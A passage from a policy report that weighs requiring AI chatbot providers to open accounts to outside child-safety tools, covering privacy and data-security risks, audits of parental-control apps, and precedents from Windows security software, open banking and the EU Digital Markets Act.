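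Weak first-party tools strengthen the case for letting families use outside ones, but they don't show that outside tools would work better. A settings manager can only switch on the features a platform has built. If Instagram's sensitive content filter lets sexual videos through, an outside app that switches the filter on won't block them. To do better, an outside tool would need its own filter or a way to alert parents to what the platform missed.

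The tests also concern social networks, so they provide little evidence about how well ChatGPT's parental controls work. First-party controls for chatbots are still changing quickly. In October 2026, Meta began showing parents their children's chat topics in its separate Meta AI app too (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*).

First-party tools still have the advantage that a company can switch them on for every child. A proposed settlement between Meta and a group of state attorneys general would block teenagers' apps from midnight to 6 a.m. by default, according to AARP's *Proposed $18 Billion Meta Settlement Gives Families More Control*. Even a moderately effective default like this could prevent more harm overall than an excellent tool that 5% of families use.

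### What a trial with chatbots would need

Researchers could test a monitor for AI accounts much as Piccardi and colleagues tested their extension. They would recruit families who wanted the tool and give it to a random half of them immediately and the rest a few months later. Because all the families wanted a monitor, more careful parenting would be unlikely to explain a difference between the groups. The researchers would need to ask the teenagers as well as the parents, and check whether the teenagers had moved to other chatbots.

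Serious harm is rare, so the trial would have to be large. Suppose 2% of teenagers have a serious crisis in a year and the tool halves that rate. The researchers would need about 2,300 teenagers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the tool cut the rate only to 1.5%, they would need nearly 11,000 in each. A smaller trial could measure more common outcomes, such as how many harmful replies reached a child and how soon an adult found out.

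Toolmakers could start with a trial among volunteers on Android, where some monitors already read both sides of a chat. A comparable trial on iPhones would be difficult without access from the AI providers, so supporters of a mandate can fairly say that this is one reason evidence is lacking. A provider that wanted to settle the question could open its consumer accounts to a few toolmakers for a year and let independent researchers publish the results.

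## What would access do to privacy and data security?

Of the three duties, account delegation would reduce privacy the most, because it would give a second company copies of private conversations. An in-line filter would also scan them, but it could discard each message after checking it. Fair developer access wouldn't give outside companies access to consumer accounts, but it could encourage monitoring companies to send more children's messages to AI providers for analysis, as Aura's researchers did with OpenAI's models.

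### Other people's messages

A child who agrees to share her messages can't consent on behalf of the people who write to her. This is probably the hardest privacy problem on social media, because bullying and grooming reach a child through other people's messages, and a monitoring tool that excluded those messages would miss much of the danger.

The Cato Institute objected to Sammy's Law on the grounds that a child who writes to a friend in confidence may not know that the company that provides the friend's safety tool receives a copy. Cato fears that children would stop confiding in each other about serious subjects if another child's parents, or the police, might find out.

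Group chats make the problem worse. Suppose one child in ten has a monitor. If a boy writes to one friend, there is a 10% chance that an outside company receives his message. If he writes to a group of nine others, the chance rises to 61%, assuming families decide independently.

A leak at the monitoring company uKnowKids shows how many messages such a company can collect. A badly configured database exposed the profiles of 1,700 children and almost 7 million private text messages, according to Trend Micro's *Child Tracker App uKnowkids Data Leak Exposed Weak Database*. That is about 4,000 messages per child. Many presumably came from friends and relatives who had never heard of the company.

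A friend's mother could always have picked up his phone and read the messages, as supporters can point out, but she wouldn't have kept thousands of them on a company's server.

The objection is much weaker for an ordinary chatbot. The 15-year-old who asks how to skip meals is talking to a model, so access wouldn't expose a second person's messages. A plain chatbot account also doesn't hold a list of friends' profiles like the one Cambridge Analytica exploited.

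These conversations still include other people's information, though. A group chat with a chatbot in it raises the same problem as a group chat on Instagram. A pupil might upload a class list, or a screenshot of a friend's messages to ask how to answer them. If she has connected her email to the chatbot, its replies may quote emails from people who don't know she uses one.

A law could deal with most of these risks by limiting what the interface sends. Providers could exclude uploaded files and material from connected apps by default, and group chats unless every member agreed. The monitor would then miss some bullying, but it would still receive the conversations that worry parents most.

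No such rule would work for what users write about others in their own words. A girl may tell a chatbot that her friend is pregnant or that her mother drinks. Removing the friend's name wouldn't help much, because the girl's father could probably guess who the friend was. Reading the chat is more like reading a diary than intercepting a letter, so this is less of an objection to monitoring chatbots in particular, but the friend still has no say in whether he reads about her.

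### What a copy of the conversation exposes

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't post online, and Hinduja found that many teenagers turn to them for emotional support. A few months of such chats could reveal a user's health, sexuality, debts and family quarrels, mostly in her own words.

AI providers don't keep all conversation data private themselves. The California State Assembly cites a Stanford study which found that AI companies use people's chats to train their models by default, and that some keep the chats indefinitely. The OECD's *Major AI Chatbots Leak User Conversations to Advertising Trackers* (2026) describes a study of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity that found all four had leaked sensitive conversation data to advertising companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok.

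A monitoring company therefore wouldn't always be the first outsider to receive something from a chat. But this is a better argument for stopping the leaks than for adding another recipient. A monitor that covered several chatbots would hold conversations from all of them, so thieves could learn more by breaking into it than by breaking into any single AI provider.

Account delegation normally works through an access token, a digital key that lets a program into an account without a password. In 2025, thieves stole a large number of these tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft. Many businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, the service where they keep their customer records.

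The intruders had got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, as early as March, CyberScoop reported. They later reached Drift's cloud servers and took its customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that between August 8 and August 18 the intruders used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and for keys to other systems. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have lost data, according to CyberScoop. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on August 20.

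The thieves in the Drift case didn't need to find a flaw in Salesforce itself. Similarly, an AI provider with excellent security could lose its users' conversations through a careless monitoring company. The Drift victims were businesses, which could at least search their records for signs of the theft, but few parents could do that.

The same case suggests that the damage would mostly be limited to families who had connected a tool. The thieves used other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google accounts, and Larsen and colleagues say the thieves could have reached only accounts whose owners had linked them to Drift.

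A flaw in the provider's own interface could expose many more people. Cato cites a 2023 breach of a T-Mobile API that exposed data from 37 million accounts. It also worries that the House bill's 30-day deadline would lead companies to rush the new interfaces. The Senate bill's 180 days would be more reasonable, though still not long to build an interface to children's private messages.

A second breach in 2025 did less harm because the supplier held less sensitive data. Mixpanel, an analytics company, helped OpenAI study how developers used its API. Attackers got into Mixpanel's systems with a fraudulent text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). heise online's *OpenAI reports data theft at web analytics service provider Mixpanel* lists names, email addresses and approximate locations among the data that may have leaked,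 but no chats, passwords or API keys. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) later added that the breach also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, including some who had written to its help centre.

Mixpanel noticed the intrusion in early November but didn't send OpenAI the affected data until November 25. If a third-party safety tool were breached, a family might wait just as long to learn that someone had copied their child's chats.

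Unlike a monitor, a settings manager can do its job without reading conversations. A breach at a company that could only set quiet hours and turn off voice chat would leak no conversations. A delegation duty limited to settings would therefore avoid most of the privacy risk, but it wouldn't help the girl's father learn about her question.

### How safe are the monitoring companies?

Parental-control apps have a poor record on privacy and data security, and the record is worst among apps that parents install from outside the official stores. Between May and November 2024, Maier, Tanczer and Klausner examined the code, network traffic and privacy policies of 20 Android apps from Google's Play Store and 20 available only from other websites (*Surveillance Disguised as Protection*, 2025).

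| Finding | 20 apps from the Play Store | 20 apps from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of permissions requested | 34.9 | 44.4 |
| Average number that Android classes as dangerous | 11.8 | 21 |
| Average number of trackers | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Apps with a privacy policy that covered them | 19 | 10 |
| Apps that disguised their name on the phone | 0 | 17 |
| Apps found to send data without standard encryption | 0 | 3 |

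The apps from outside the store often had names like "Settings" or "WiFi Service". Seventeen came with instructions to switch off Android's malware scanner, which leaves the child's phone open to other harmful software. Twelve were advertised as able to monitor dating apps for adults, which suggests some of their customers spy on partners. Maier and colleagues found that nine of the 20 matched known signs of stalkerware, software for secretly tracking another person.

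Bark was one of the 20 apps from outside the store, but it didn't disguise itself and had a relevant privacy policy. So where an app comes from is only a rough guide to how it behaves.

Official stores didn't guarantee good practice either. *Angel or Devil* (Feal, Calciati and colleagues, 2020) examined 46 parental-control apps from the Play Store with more than 20 million installations in total. It found that 72% shared data with outside companies that their privacy policies didn't mention, 34% sent personal information without proper consent, and 11% sent personal data unencrypted.

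Another audit that year, *Betrayed by the Guardian* (2020), covered 39 products, including home network devices, Windows programs, browser extensions and Android apps. The researchers found 135 vulnerabilities. Five of the 13 Android systems let an attacker take over the parent's account and, through it, the child's phone. Two months after the researchers warned the companies, only ten had replied, three of them with automatic messages.

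Those audits are old, but a recent case was just as bad. In *Kids360*, Kaiser (2026) reported on an app whose parent version has more than 10 million downloads. While a family was setting up the app, an outsider could join it by guessing a six-digit code, and then see where the child was, block apps on the child's phone and change the code that the parent needed to remove the software. The outsider kept this access because the app identified parents by a number that never changed. Kaiser's firm, Security Research Labs, told the maker in April, but the attack still worked when the firm tested the app again in June.

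The best reply is that families already use these apps, and an official interface could let them share less data. All 20 apps from outside the Play Store and 14 of the 20 in it used Android's accessibility permission, which can let an app read what other apps show on screen. A tool with an access token for ChatGPT could receive the chats without seeing bank details or messages in other apps.

Tokens would also be safer than passwords, because a stolen token could expose less and the family could cancel it. In 2024, intruders took 1.97 million account records from SpyX, one of the monitoring apps in the 2025 study. The stolen data included login details for Apple's iCloud, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Parental-control app SpyX suffers data breach exposing 2 million users*.

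But an interface wouldn't automatically replace the older methods. A monitoring company that still wanted to check Snapchat would keep its access to the screen, and the token would add to that access. A law could prevent some of this by barring registered companies from capturing chats from the screen on any service that offers the interface.

Outsiders can get at conversations even when providers refuse to build an interface. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two browser extensions that copied a real AI assistant and secretly sent users' ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations to thieves. Urban VPN, an extension with more than 6 million users, intercepted and sold AI chats, according to the OECD's *Urban VPN Chrome Extension Secretly Harvests Millions of AI Chatbot Conversations* (2025). In June 2026, researchers reported that two working ad blockers had captured the chats of about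 90,000 people on eight AI services (Daily Security Review's *PromptSnatcher Extensions Stole AI Chats From 90,000 Users*). An access mandate wouldn't stop the people behind such extensions, and it might help them if users grew used to approving requests to read their chats.

### Privacy from parents

Even a secure tool can harm a child by revealing to her parents something she had good reason to hide. A gay teenager might ask a chatbot how to come out, or whether his parents would throw him out. The California State Assembly notes that the loss of privacy can be especially serious for LGBTQ+ young people, who rely on online support networks. Maier and colleagues warn that monitoring could out teenagers who haven't told anyone.

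Sammy's Law lets a company report harms such as depression and harassment to parents, but not that their child is gay. The messages that show a boy is depressed, however, may also reveal that he is gay. Because the U.S. Senate bill limits what an alert may contain, a careful company could write "signs of depression" and leave out the messages, but his parents would probably still ask him what was wrong.

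The danger is greater for a child whose parent is the threat. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot that her father hits her. Violence and sexual abuse are on the bill's list, and the bill doesn't expressly stop the company from alerting him. The company may report the abuse to the authorities instead, and it may keep that report from the family if telling them would put her at risk of serious harm. The bill also ends the tool's access if the company learns that the parent who connected it has lost legal rights over the child, or that a court has temporarily changed custody. None of this protects a girl whose abuse nobody has discovered yet. A law for AI accounts should at least forbid a company from alerting a parent whom the child has accused.

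Supporters can point out that, under the Senate bill, children 13 and older would decide for themselves whether to connect a tool. Companies would also have to tell every monitored child what they collect, which would rule out the disguised apps in the 2025 study. These rules would protect children, but how much depends on the family. A parent who pays for the phone can make monitoring a condition of using it. Under the House version, the parent wouldn't need the child's agreement at all.

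First-party controls also cause conflict between parents and children, so keeping outside companies away wouldn't settle it. Bourdoucen and Lindqvist (2025) interviewed 20 people about Apple's Family Sharing and described problems negotiating boundaries within the family. The family accounts in the CHATBOT Act could cause the same tension.

Outside tools also raise the question of who controls the record once the child grows up. Maier and colleagues found that only the account holder, usually the parent, could exercise data rights over what the apps from outside the store had collected. None of those apps' policies gave monitored children a way to see or delete the data when they turned 18.

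### Police, subpoenas and encryption

Sammy's Law lets a safety company pass a child's data to anyone "reasonably able to prevent or lessen" a serious and imminent threat. Cato expects companies to report too much to the police, because a company that stayed silent before a death might face a ruinous lawsuit. Reporting every joke that might be a threat would be safer for the company. Cato cites research linking children's contact with the police to more illegal behaviour and a greater chance of later arrest.

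The Senate bill allows these reports but doesn't require them. The company has to decide in good faith that the threat is real, and it must normally tell the family about the report. These limits don't remove the fear of lawsuits, and errors could be very common. A company that used the first filter in the earlier example and forwarded every flag would send the police 22 false reports for each correct one. Errors may be more common with chatbots, because people use them to write crime stories and to say things they don't mean.

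Cato would let companies share such messages only with a parent, who knows the child and can tell a joke from a threat. That would work well in most families, but it would be dangerous for a child whose parent is violent. A better rule might require a trained person to read the conversation before anyone calls the police, and keep a separate way to report cases to child-protection services.

Cato is also concerned about government demands for data. American agencies can issue administrative subpoenas without a judge's approval, and Cato says the government has recently abused them to silence critics. The Senate bill would let a safety company answer a government request that comes with a court order, a warrant, or a subpoena from a judicial officer or a grand jury. But another clause permits any disclosure "required by law", and an agency might argue that its own subpoena qualifies. Congress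 could prevent this by explicitly excluding administrative subpoenas.

A law that protects chats only at the AI provider would leave a similar gap. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a proposal from three consumer and children's groups, would require the authorities to get a wiretap warrant to obtain chats from a company that offers a chatbot. A monitoring company usually doesn't offer one, so its copy of the same chats would fall outside the rule. To close the gap, the warrant requirement would have to cover any company that holds the chats.

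The same proposal would give users a right to download their chats at any time in a form that software can read. An adult could then give the file to a safety tool of her choice to check, for example, whether her chatbot had been encouraging a delusion. The tool's provider would not need ongoing access to her account. Downloads would not work for urgent alerts, but they would give adults some of the benefits of delegation.

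Cato's objection about encryption is strong for private messaging but weaker for today's chatbots. An encrypted messaging service has no readable messages to hand over, but adding a safety company as a recipient creates a copy that the government can demand. A chatbot provider already has the text, so a mandate would only add a second company from which the government could demand it. The objection could become stronger for chatbots if people began using models that run entirely on their phones, because requiring those conversations to be exported would create the only copy outside the device.

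### Which remedies would work?

Account delegation works best with narrow permissions. A family could choose separately whether a tool may change settings, check for danger or store whole conversations. The Senate bill covers both managing an account and receiving its data, and doesn't clearly let a family grant one without the other. Tokens should also expire quickly. After the Drift theft, Larsen and colleagues advised companies to limit session length, and Kaiser recommended credentials that change with each session and interfaces that return only the data a tool needs.

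Delegation is also compatible with alerts that leave out transcripts. The California State Assembly describes two such products already on sale. Bark notifies parents only when it detects a problem, and Aura says it shows them changes in a child's social activity without revealing private conversations. This keeps a teenager's messages from a curious parent, but it doesn't protect them from theft, because the company's software still has to read them. It also makes false alarms harder to recognise. A father who sees only "possible eating disorder" can't tell whether his daughter asked how to skip meals or wanted help with a biology essay.

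Short retention would help with all three duties. An in-line filter could delete each message right after checking it. Under fair developer access, the AI provider that analysed a child's messages for a monitoring company should delete them too. For delegation, the Senate bill's five-day limit is a good start, but the platform must keep each item available to the tool for 30 days. A thief with a working token could therefore fetch up to a month of messages, including messages the safety company had already deleted. A shorter window would reduce that risk but make it harder to spot a pattern that develops over weeks.

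Certification is most important for delegation and in-line filtering, where an outside company reads conversations in a consumer account. However, some products with official approval have had serious security failures. *Betrayed by the Guardian* found that Kidoz, an app with a kidSAFE children's privacy certificate, sent account passwords without encryption. It also cites earlier audits of three parenting apps that the South Korean government had made mandatory. One of those apps let strangers read children's messages. European or national security centres had recommended some of the apps that failed in Feal and colleagues' study. One of the extensions that stole ChatGPT conversations had 600,000 users and Google's "Featured" badge, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026).

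Those centres had rated how well the apps worked, but not how they treated private data. EPFL's *Parental control or parent trap* (2021) reports that the researchers wanted a security and privacy analysis to help parents choose. A useful certificate would require experts to attack the product before it received any data, and again after major updates. The regulator would also need to cut off access for a company like the maker of Kids360 while it fixed a serious flaw, which the Senate bill allows. Cato warns that registration and yearly audits could be too expensive for new companies. That concern is fair, and publicly funding the tests would address it better than making them easier.

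Filters that run on the user's own device would remove much of the need to trust the toolmaker. Feal and colleagues note that monitoring data can stay on the child's phone when the parent checks it there, but that apps with a separate parent version often upload the data to a central server. With account delegation, the AI provider could send the girl's chats to software on her phone. A small guardrail model would check them there and send only a short alert to her father. If thieves broke into the toolmaker's systems, they would find alerts instead of her conversations. Because the chats come from her account, the software could also check what she had typed on a borrowed laptop.

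The main drawback is accuracy. The small general filters in Farinhas and colleagues' test raised far too many false alarms to be useful. A small model trained for this one task might do much better, but its maker would have to show that. The girl could also delete the software, so the provider should tell her father if the software stopped collecting the chats.

In-line filtering is harder to do on the device, because the chatbot's app would have to pass each reply to the filter before showing it, and any device without the filter would be unprotected. For this kind of filtering, it may be better for the AI provider to run the outside company's filter on its own servers, much as Chrome itself applies the rules that ad blockers supply. The conversation would then stay with the provider, but the tool would be somewhat less independent.

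Fair developer access matters less for on-device filtering. A company that runs an open-weight model on a child's phone doesn't need to send the child's messages to an AI provider, so it doesn't need a legal right to use that provider's API.

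## How have access mandates worked in other industries?

British banks have had to open customers' accounts to outside companies since 2018, and about one in five people and small businesses now use the resulting services. WhatsApp has had to let other messaging apps connect to it, but very few have. Microsoft has long had to give outside security companies the same Windows interfaces its own products use, and a mistake by one of those companies crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024.

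### Security software on Windows

Antivirus programs have traditionally run partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Code there can stop an attack early, but if it fails, it can crash the whole computer. When Microsoft tried to close the kernel to outside companies in 64-bit versions of Windows Vista, the antivirus company Symantec complained to EU regulators. In 2006, Microsoft agreed to give security companies a way to access the kernel, according to Stratechery, a technology newsletter.

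Three years later, Microsoft gave the European Commission a broader public undertaking as part of a competition case. It agreed to document every Windows interface that its own security products used and to let competing products use those interfaces too (Microsoft, 2009). If publishing an interface would create a security risk, Microsoft could license it privately, without royalties and on fair terms. Microsoft could end the undertaking after ten years with a year's notice.

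The promise gave competitors whatever interfaces Microsoft's own products had, rather than a fixed list, so it covered new versions of Windows without anyone rewriting it. A similar rule for AI could go further than Sammy's Law, under which a tool can do only what the child can do. If OpenAI's software flagged a teenager's chat for its reviewers, for example, an outside monitor might be entitled to the same flag.

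However, such a rule gives outsiders nothing on services where the provider has no comparable tool of its own, and families may need outside help most on those services.

### Was the undertaking to blame for the CrowdStrike crash?

On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software. The update made Falcon look for 21 pieces of information when another part of the program supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read the missing one from memory it shouldn't have accessed. Because Falcon was running in the kernel, the core of the operating system, this error crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again whenever they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals cancelled operations (Armangau, 2024, *European Commission denies responsibility for massive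 Microsoft IT outage*).

According to Brussels Signal's *Microsoft blames EU for global IT outage* (2024), a Microsoft spokesperson blamed the 2009 undertaking for the outage, saying the company "cannot legally wall off its operating system" as Apple does. The Commission answered that Microsoft was free to adapt its security and had never raised concerns about security, before or after the outage. The Internet Governance Project (2024), a research group, argued that public policy had contributed, because Microsoft had built ways around its own kernel protection to satisfy regulators. An opinion article, *Responsibility shifted*, countered that the agreement had not stopped Microsoft from offering security companies an interface outside the kernel.

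The wording of the undertaking supports the Commission. It required equal access, which Microsoft could have provided by moving all security software, including its own, out of the kernel. Apple began moving third-party security tools out of the Mac's kernel in 2019. But Microsoft does have a point, because it couldn't keep the kernel for its own products and shut everyone else out. Any safer design had to work for competitors that had already complained to regulators.

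Microsoft has since built that design into its Windows endpoint security platform, which became generally available on November 17, 2026, 28 months after the crash. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) explains that security products can now run as ordinary programs, get notified by Windows of activity such as file changes, and block that activity. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release products that use the platform by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike planned to do so in early 2027. But CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment" its kernel protection, so outside code will probably stay in the kernel for some time.

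Microsoft has also tightened its conditions for security companies, which must test their incident response and follow safe practices when releasing updates, according to BornCity's *Microsoft blocks virus scanners from kernel access*. The article also raises the question of whether the kernel changes are partly a marketing exercise.

In-line filtering carries the most similar risk of the three duties on AI providers. A faulty filter could hold up every reply it had to check, though it wouldn't crash a child's phone. Anthropic's hook for employers limits the damage by running the outside company's code on that company's server and setting a time limit. A law could require providers to send each reply out for a verdict while leaving them free to isolate the filter in this way. It could also require toolmakers to try each update on a small group of users first. Account delegation is much safer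 in this respect because the chatbot keeps working if a monitor fails.

### Open banking in Europe

Open banking is the closest precedent for account delegation. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which took effect in January 2018, a customer can authorise a licensed company to read her bank accounts or make payments from them. For example, a customer with accounts at three banks can see all her spending in one budgeting app. She gives permission by logging in at each bank, so the app doesn't need her passwords. The banks can't insist on a contract with the app's maker or charge it for this basic access.

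The EU left banks a lot of freedom in designing their interfaces, and the quality varied. Britain's competition authority was stricter and ordered the nine largest banks to use one common standard and to pay for the organisation that wrote it, now called Open Banking Limited. Five of the nine still missed the January 2018 launch deadline.

People in the UK were slow to start using open banking. In March 2021, more than three years after the launch, only one in 17 consumers and small businesses used it, but by March 2025 one in five did, or 13.3 million active users, according to Open Banking Limited. The organisation counted more than 19 million "user connections" in mid-2026, but The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* notes that someone who uses several services can be counted more than once. A mandate for AI providers would therefore probably not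 lead millions of families to connect a monitor within its first year.

The interfaces work well but not perfectly. Open Banking Limited reports that in September 2026 they were available 99.51% of the time on average, and 0.48% of requests failed. That amounts to about three and a half hours of downtime and 14 million failed requests in a month. If a request from a monitor for AI chats failed, the monitor could usually try again a few minutes later, and its alert would only be late. An in-line filter has to check each message before the chatbot answers, so after a failed request the chatbot would have to answer without the check or not answer at all. At the same failure rate, this would happen about three times a month to a child who sends 20 messages a day.

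Fraud figures for open banking are fairly reassuring. Delesalle and Davey (2026), in *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor*, found that about one in 6,000 open banking payments in 2025 was fraudulent, compared with one in 2,500 across the wider payments industry. By value, open banking did worse, losing 0.035% of the money to fraud compared with 0.026% across the industry. Delesalle and Davey, who work for Open Banking Limited, suggest this is because people use open banking more for large transfers. The share of open banking payments that were fraudulent also doubled, from 0.012% in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.024% in the first quarter of 2026.

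In more than two-thirds of the cases in early 2026, criminals tricked customers into making the payment themselves, so better security at the bank or the app would not necessarily have stopped them. Some of the outside companies also had fraud rates well above average, which their size and type of product didn't explain. A regulator that checked toolmakers only when they registered could miss such differences.

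These figures cover payments, so they reveal little about how often companies with read access to accounts misuse or lose the data. A customer may spot a stolen payment on her next statement, but she can't tell from her chat history whether someone has copied it.

Open banking also shows a drawback of making permission expire. At first, customers had to log in at their bank again every 90 days or the app lost access, and many didn't bother. Britain relaxed the rule in 2022, and the EU extended the period to 180 days. Short-lived permission protects privacy, but if a 15-year-old had to renew a monitor's access every three months, she could end the monitoring by forgetting. A law could at least require the provider to warn both her and her parent before permission expired.

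Banks paid most of the cost. A study for the European Commission estimated the one-off cost of building the interfaces at about €2.2 billion across the EU. AI providers would probably pay much less in total, since there are only a few large ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic already run comparable interfaces for employers. The maker of a small companion app would find the cost harder to bear, which is a good reason to exempt providers below a certain size.

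### The American fight over fees

In the United States, budgeting apps became popular before any mandate took effect. They asked customers for their bank passwords and copied the data they needed from the bank's website, much as some monitoring apps log in as the child. Banks and technology companies later developed a common interface standard, FDX, on their own. Moure and colleagues cite FDX as evidence that the market can produce secure open interfaces without regulation like Britain's and the EU's.

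The standard didn't settle who pays. Section 1033 of a 2010 law gives Americans a right to their financial data, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau didn't finish the rule implementing it until October 2024. The rule required banks to share data free of charge with companies their customers had authorised. A banking trade group and a Kentucky bank sued almost immediately. In May 2025, under a new administration, the bureau told the court that its own rule was unlawful.

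In July 2025, JPMorgan Chase told the companies that carry data between banks and apps that it would start charging them. Plaid, one of the largest, could owe $300 million a year, about three-quarters of its revenue, according to press reports. The bank argued that these companies were overloading its systems. According to an internal memo that reached the press, they had sent nearly 1.9 billion requests in June, and customers had initiated only 13% of them.

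The bureau reopened the question of fees in August, and in October a federal court blocked enforcement of the rule while the bureau reconsidered it. By mid-November, JPMorgan had reached agreements with the companies behind more than 95% of the requests.

A safety monitor would have the same problem as Plaid, because most of its requests would come while nobody was using the tool. If a mandate for account delegation or fair developer access didn't address price, a provider could comply and still charge more than a small toolmaker could pay, as Twitter did to Block Party. With delegation, the provider could reduce the number of requests by sending data only when the child had written something new.

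### Messaging and devices under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to open several kinds of interface for free. The European Commission designated WhatsApp under the Act in September 2023, and Meta had until March 2024 to publish the terms on which other messaging apps could connect. The first two apps to connect, BirdyChat and Haiket, did so in November 2025, more than two years after the designation.

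Group chats took another year. Stan (2026) reported in *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app* that only one small partner, Balsio, supported them as of December 4. Balsio is BirdyChat under a new name, according to Telecompaper's *WhatsApp opens group chats to people on other messaging apps* (2026). Ubergizmo's *WhatsApp Starts Rolling Out Group Chats With Other Messaging Apps in Europe* (2026) notes that WhatsApp's users also have to opt in.

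Meta is only partly responsible for the delay. Signal and Threema, which had among the most to offer WhatsApp's users, declined to connect because they feared for their own users' privacy. A new messaging app is also useful only if its users have people to talk to, and most of those people can already use WhatsApp directly. Safety tools wouldn't have this problem, because a monitor is useful to a family even if no other family connects it.

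Access to users' data has attracted more companies. The European Commission says around 40 developers, many of them small businesses, have connected to the gatekeepers' interfaces for moving data. Some offer tools that let people collect and manage their data from several platforms. That is a respectable number of developers for a new market, but far fewer than the roughly 140 regulated companies with a product in use in British open banking.

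Apple has resisted more openly. When it first allowed other app stores on iPhones in Europe, it offered developers new terms that included a yearly fee of €0.50 per installation above the first million. In March 2025, the Commission ordered Apple to open nine iPhone features to other companies' devices, such as showing notifications on a rival's smartwatch. Apple challenged the order in court. It has also withheld some new features from European customers, which it blames on the Act, including one that lets people control their iPhone from a Mac.

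The Commission reviewed the Act in April 2026 and concluded that it was working. In *Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose* (2026), it reported that makers of earphones and smartwatches were getting better access. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, agreed that people had more choice but complained that large technology companies circumvented the rules too often. *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) reported that many of those consulted wanted the Act to cover AI, but the Commission plans to focus on enforcing the existing rules.

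AI providers that disliked an access mandate could resist in the same ways, by designing a clumsy consent screen, taking months to approve each toolmaker, or dropping features for teenagers and blaming the law. The Commission has had to specify, feature by feature, what Apple must build, and an American regulator would need engineers who could do the same.

### How the cases compare

| | Windows security software | British open banking | WhatsApp and iPhone interfaces in the EU |
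|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Microsoft | A body that the competition authority made the nine largest banks fund | The gatekeeper, with detailed orders from the Commission to Apple |
| Who pays | Microsoft provides the interfaces free; vendors pay for their own software | Mostly the banks | Mostly the gatekeeper, though Apple has charged app developers |
| Who vets the entrants | Microsoft | The financial regulator | Mostly the gatekeeper, under the Commission's supervision |
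| Reliability | One vendor's error crashed 8.5 million computers | 99.5% availability; 0.5% of requests fail | Long delays before the first connections |
| Uptake | Very wide among businesses | One in five people and small businesses after seven years | Few apps on WhatsApp; about 40 developers using data interfaces |
| Did a market form? | It already existed, and the promise protected it | Yes | Barely in messaging; a small one for data tools |

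British open banking is the best model for account delegation. Large banks share a common standard, so a budgeting app doesn't need a different design for each one. An independent regulator decides who may connect, so a bank can't keep out a competitor by calling it unsafe. Microsoft and WhatsApp have more control over the companies that connect to them. That may be reasonable when an outsider's mistake can bring down the whole system, as it could with in-line filtering, but a toolmaker would need a way to appeal.

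The number of companies in each market depends a lot on how they earn money. Open banking companies can sell their services to lenders and shops, which save money as a result. Child-safety companies rely mostly on parents' subscriptions, and Sammy's Law would rightly stop them from selling the data.

### Would enough safety companies survive?

The Cato Institute says the costs of the House bill's registration requirements, audits and limits on data storage could keep new safety companies out of the market. If only a few companies could afford these costs, parents would pay more and have less choice.

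By a rough calculation, the audits alone wouldn't prevent a market from forming. Suppose a company spends $200,000 a year on registration, audits and legal advice, and has $50 a year left from each family after paying its other costs. It would need 4,000 families to break even. If 1% of the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17 had a paid monitor, with one child per family, the market could support about 50 companies of equal size, or about ten if those expenses were $1 million a year. In practice, a few well-known companies would probably get most of the customers.

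The outlook is worse for small and free tools. Louis Barclay gave away his browser extension for unfollowing Facebook friends, and he could hardly have paid for an annual audit. A filter for adults recovering from eating disorders might attract only a few thousand users. Large AI providers are least likely to build tools like these themselves, so a mandate with expensive entry rules could defeat much of its own purpose.

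Open banking offers two ways to lower the cost. One is to match the rules to the risk. In Europe, a company that only reads bank accounts must register and carry insurance, but unlike a company that starts payments, it doesn't need a minimum amount of capital. For AI chats, reading is usually more sensitive than changing settings, so a tool that only sets quiet hours could face the lightest rules and one that stores transcripts the strictest.

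The other is to let small companies share a connection. In Britain, an app's developer can act as the agent of a registered company, which connects to the banks and answers to the regulator. A registered safety company could do the same for small toolmakers and charge each of them a share of the audit's cost.

However, a licence doesn't guarantee that a company will offer a product. Of the 238 outside companies registered for British open banking in August 2026, at least about 100 had no product in use. The number of active companies has barely changed since March 2025, even though payments have grown quickly. To tell whether an AI mandate was working, a regulator would need to count the tools families used as well as the companies on its register.

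Registration also gives power to whoever runs the register. Cato warns that the FTC could pressure safety companies to monitor some viewpoints more than others. This danger is smaller in banking, where the regulator has little reason to care about anyone's opinions. Congress could reduce the risk by basing registration only on published tests of security and accuracy, and giving rejected companies a quick appeal to a court.

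If most small toolmakers used the same company to connect to ChatGPT, one bad update at that company could stop alerts for every family using their tools, and parents might not notice for days. The regulator could require such a company to release updates gradually and to tell families promptly when monitoring stopped.

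## Can a government compel access, and who is liable?

American courts would probably accept an account delegation duty more readily than an in-line filtering duty, but no court has ruled on either for a chatbot. A federal law protects companies that help people block material online, but it doesn't require AI providers to give those companies access. If an outside tool failed and a child was harmed, the family might have to sue both the provider and the toolmaker. Sammy's Law would settle only a small part of that dispute.

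### What the Supreme Court said about platforms

The First Amendment stops American governments from restricting speech, and it usually stops them from forcing publishers to carry other people's speech. In 1974, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticised.

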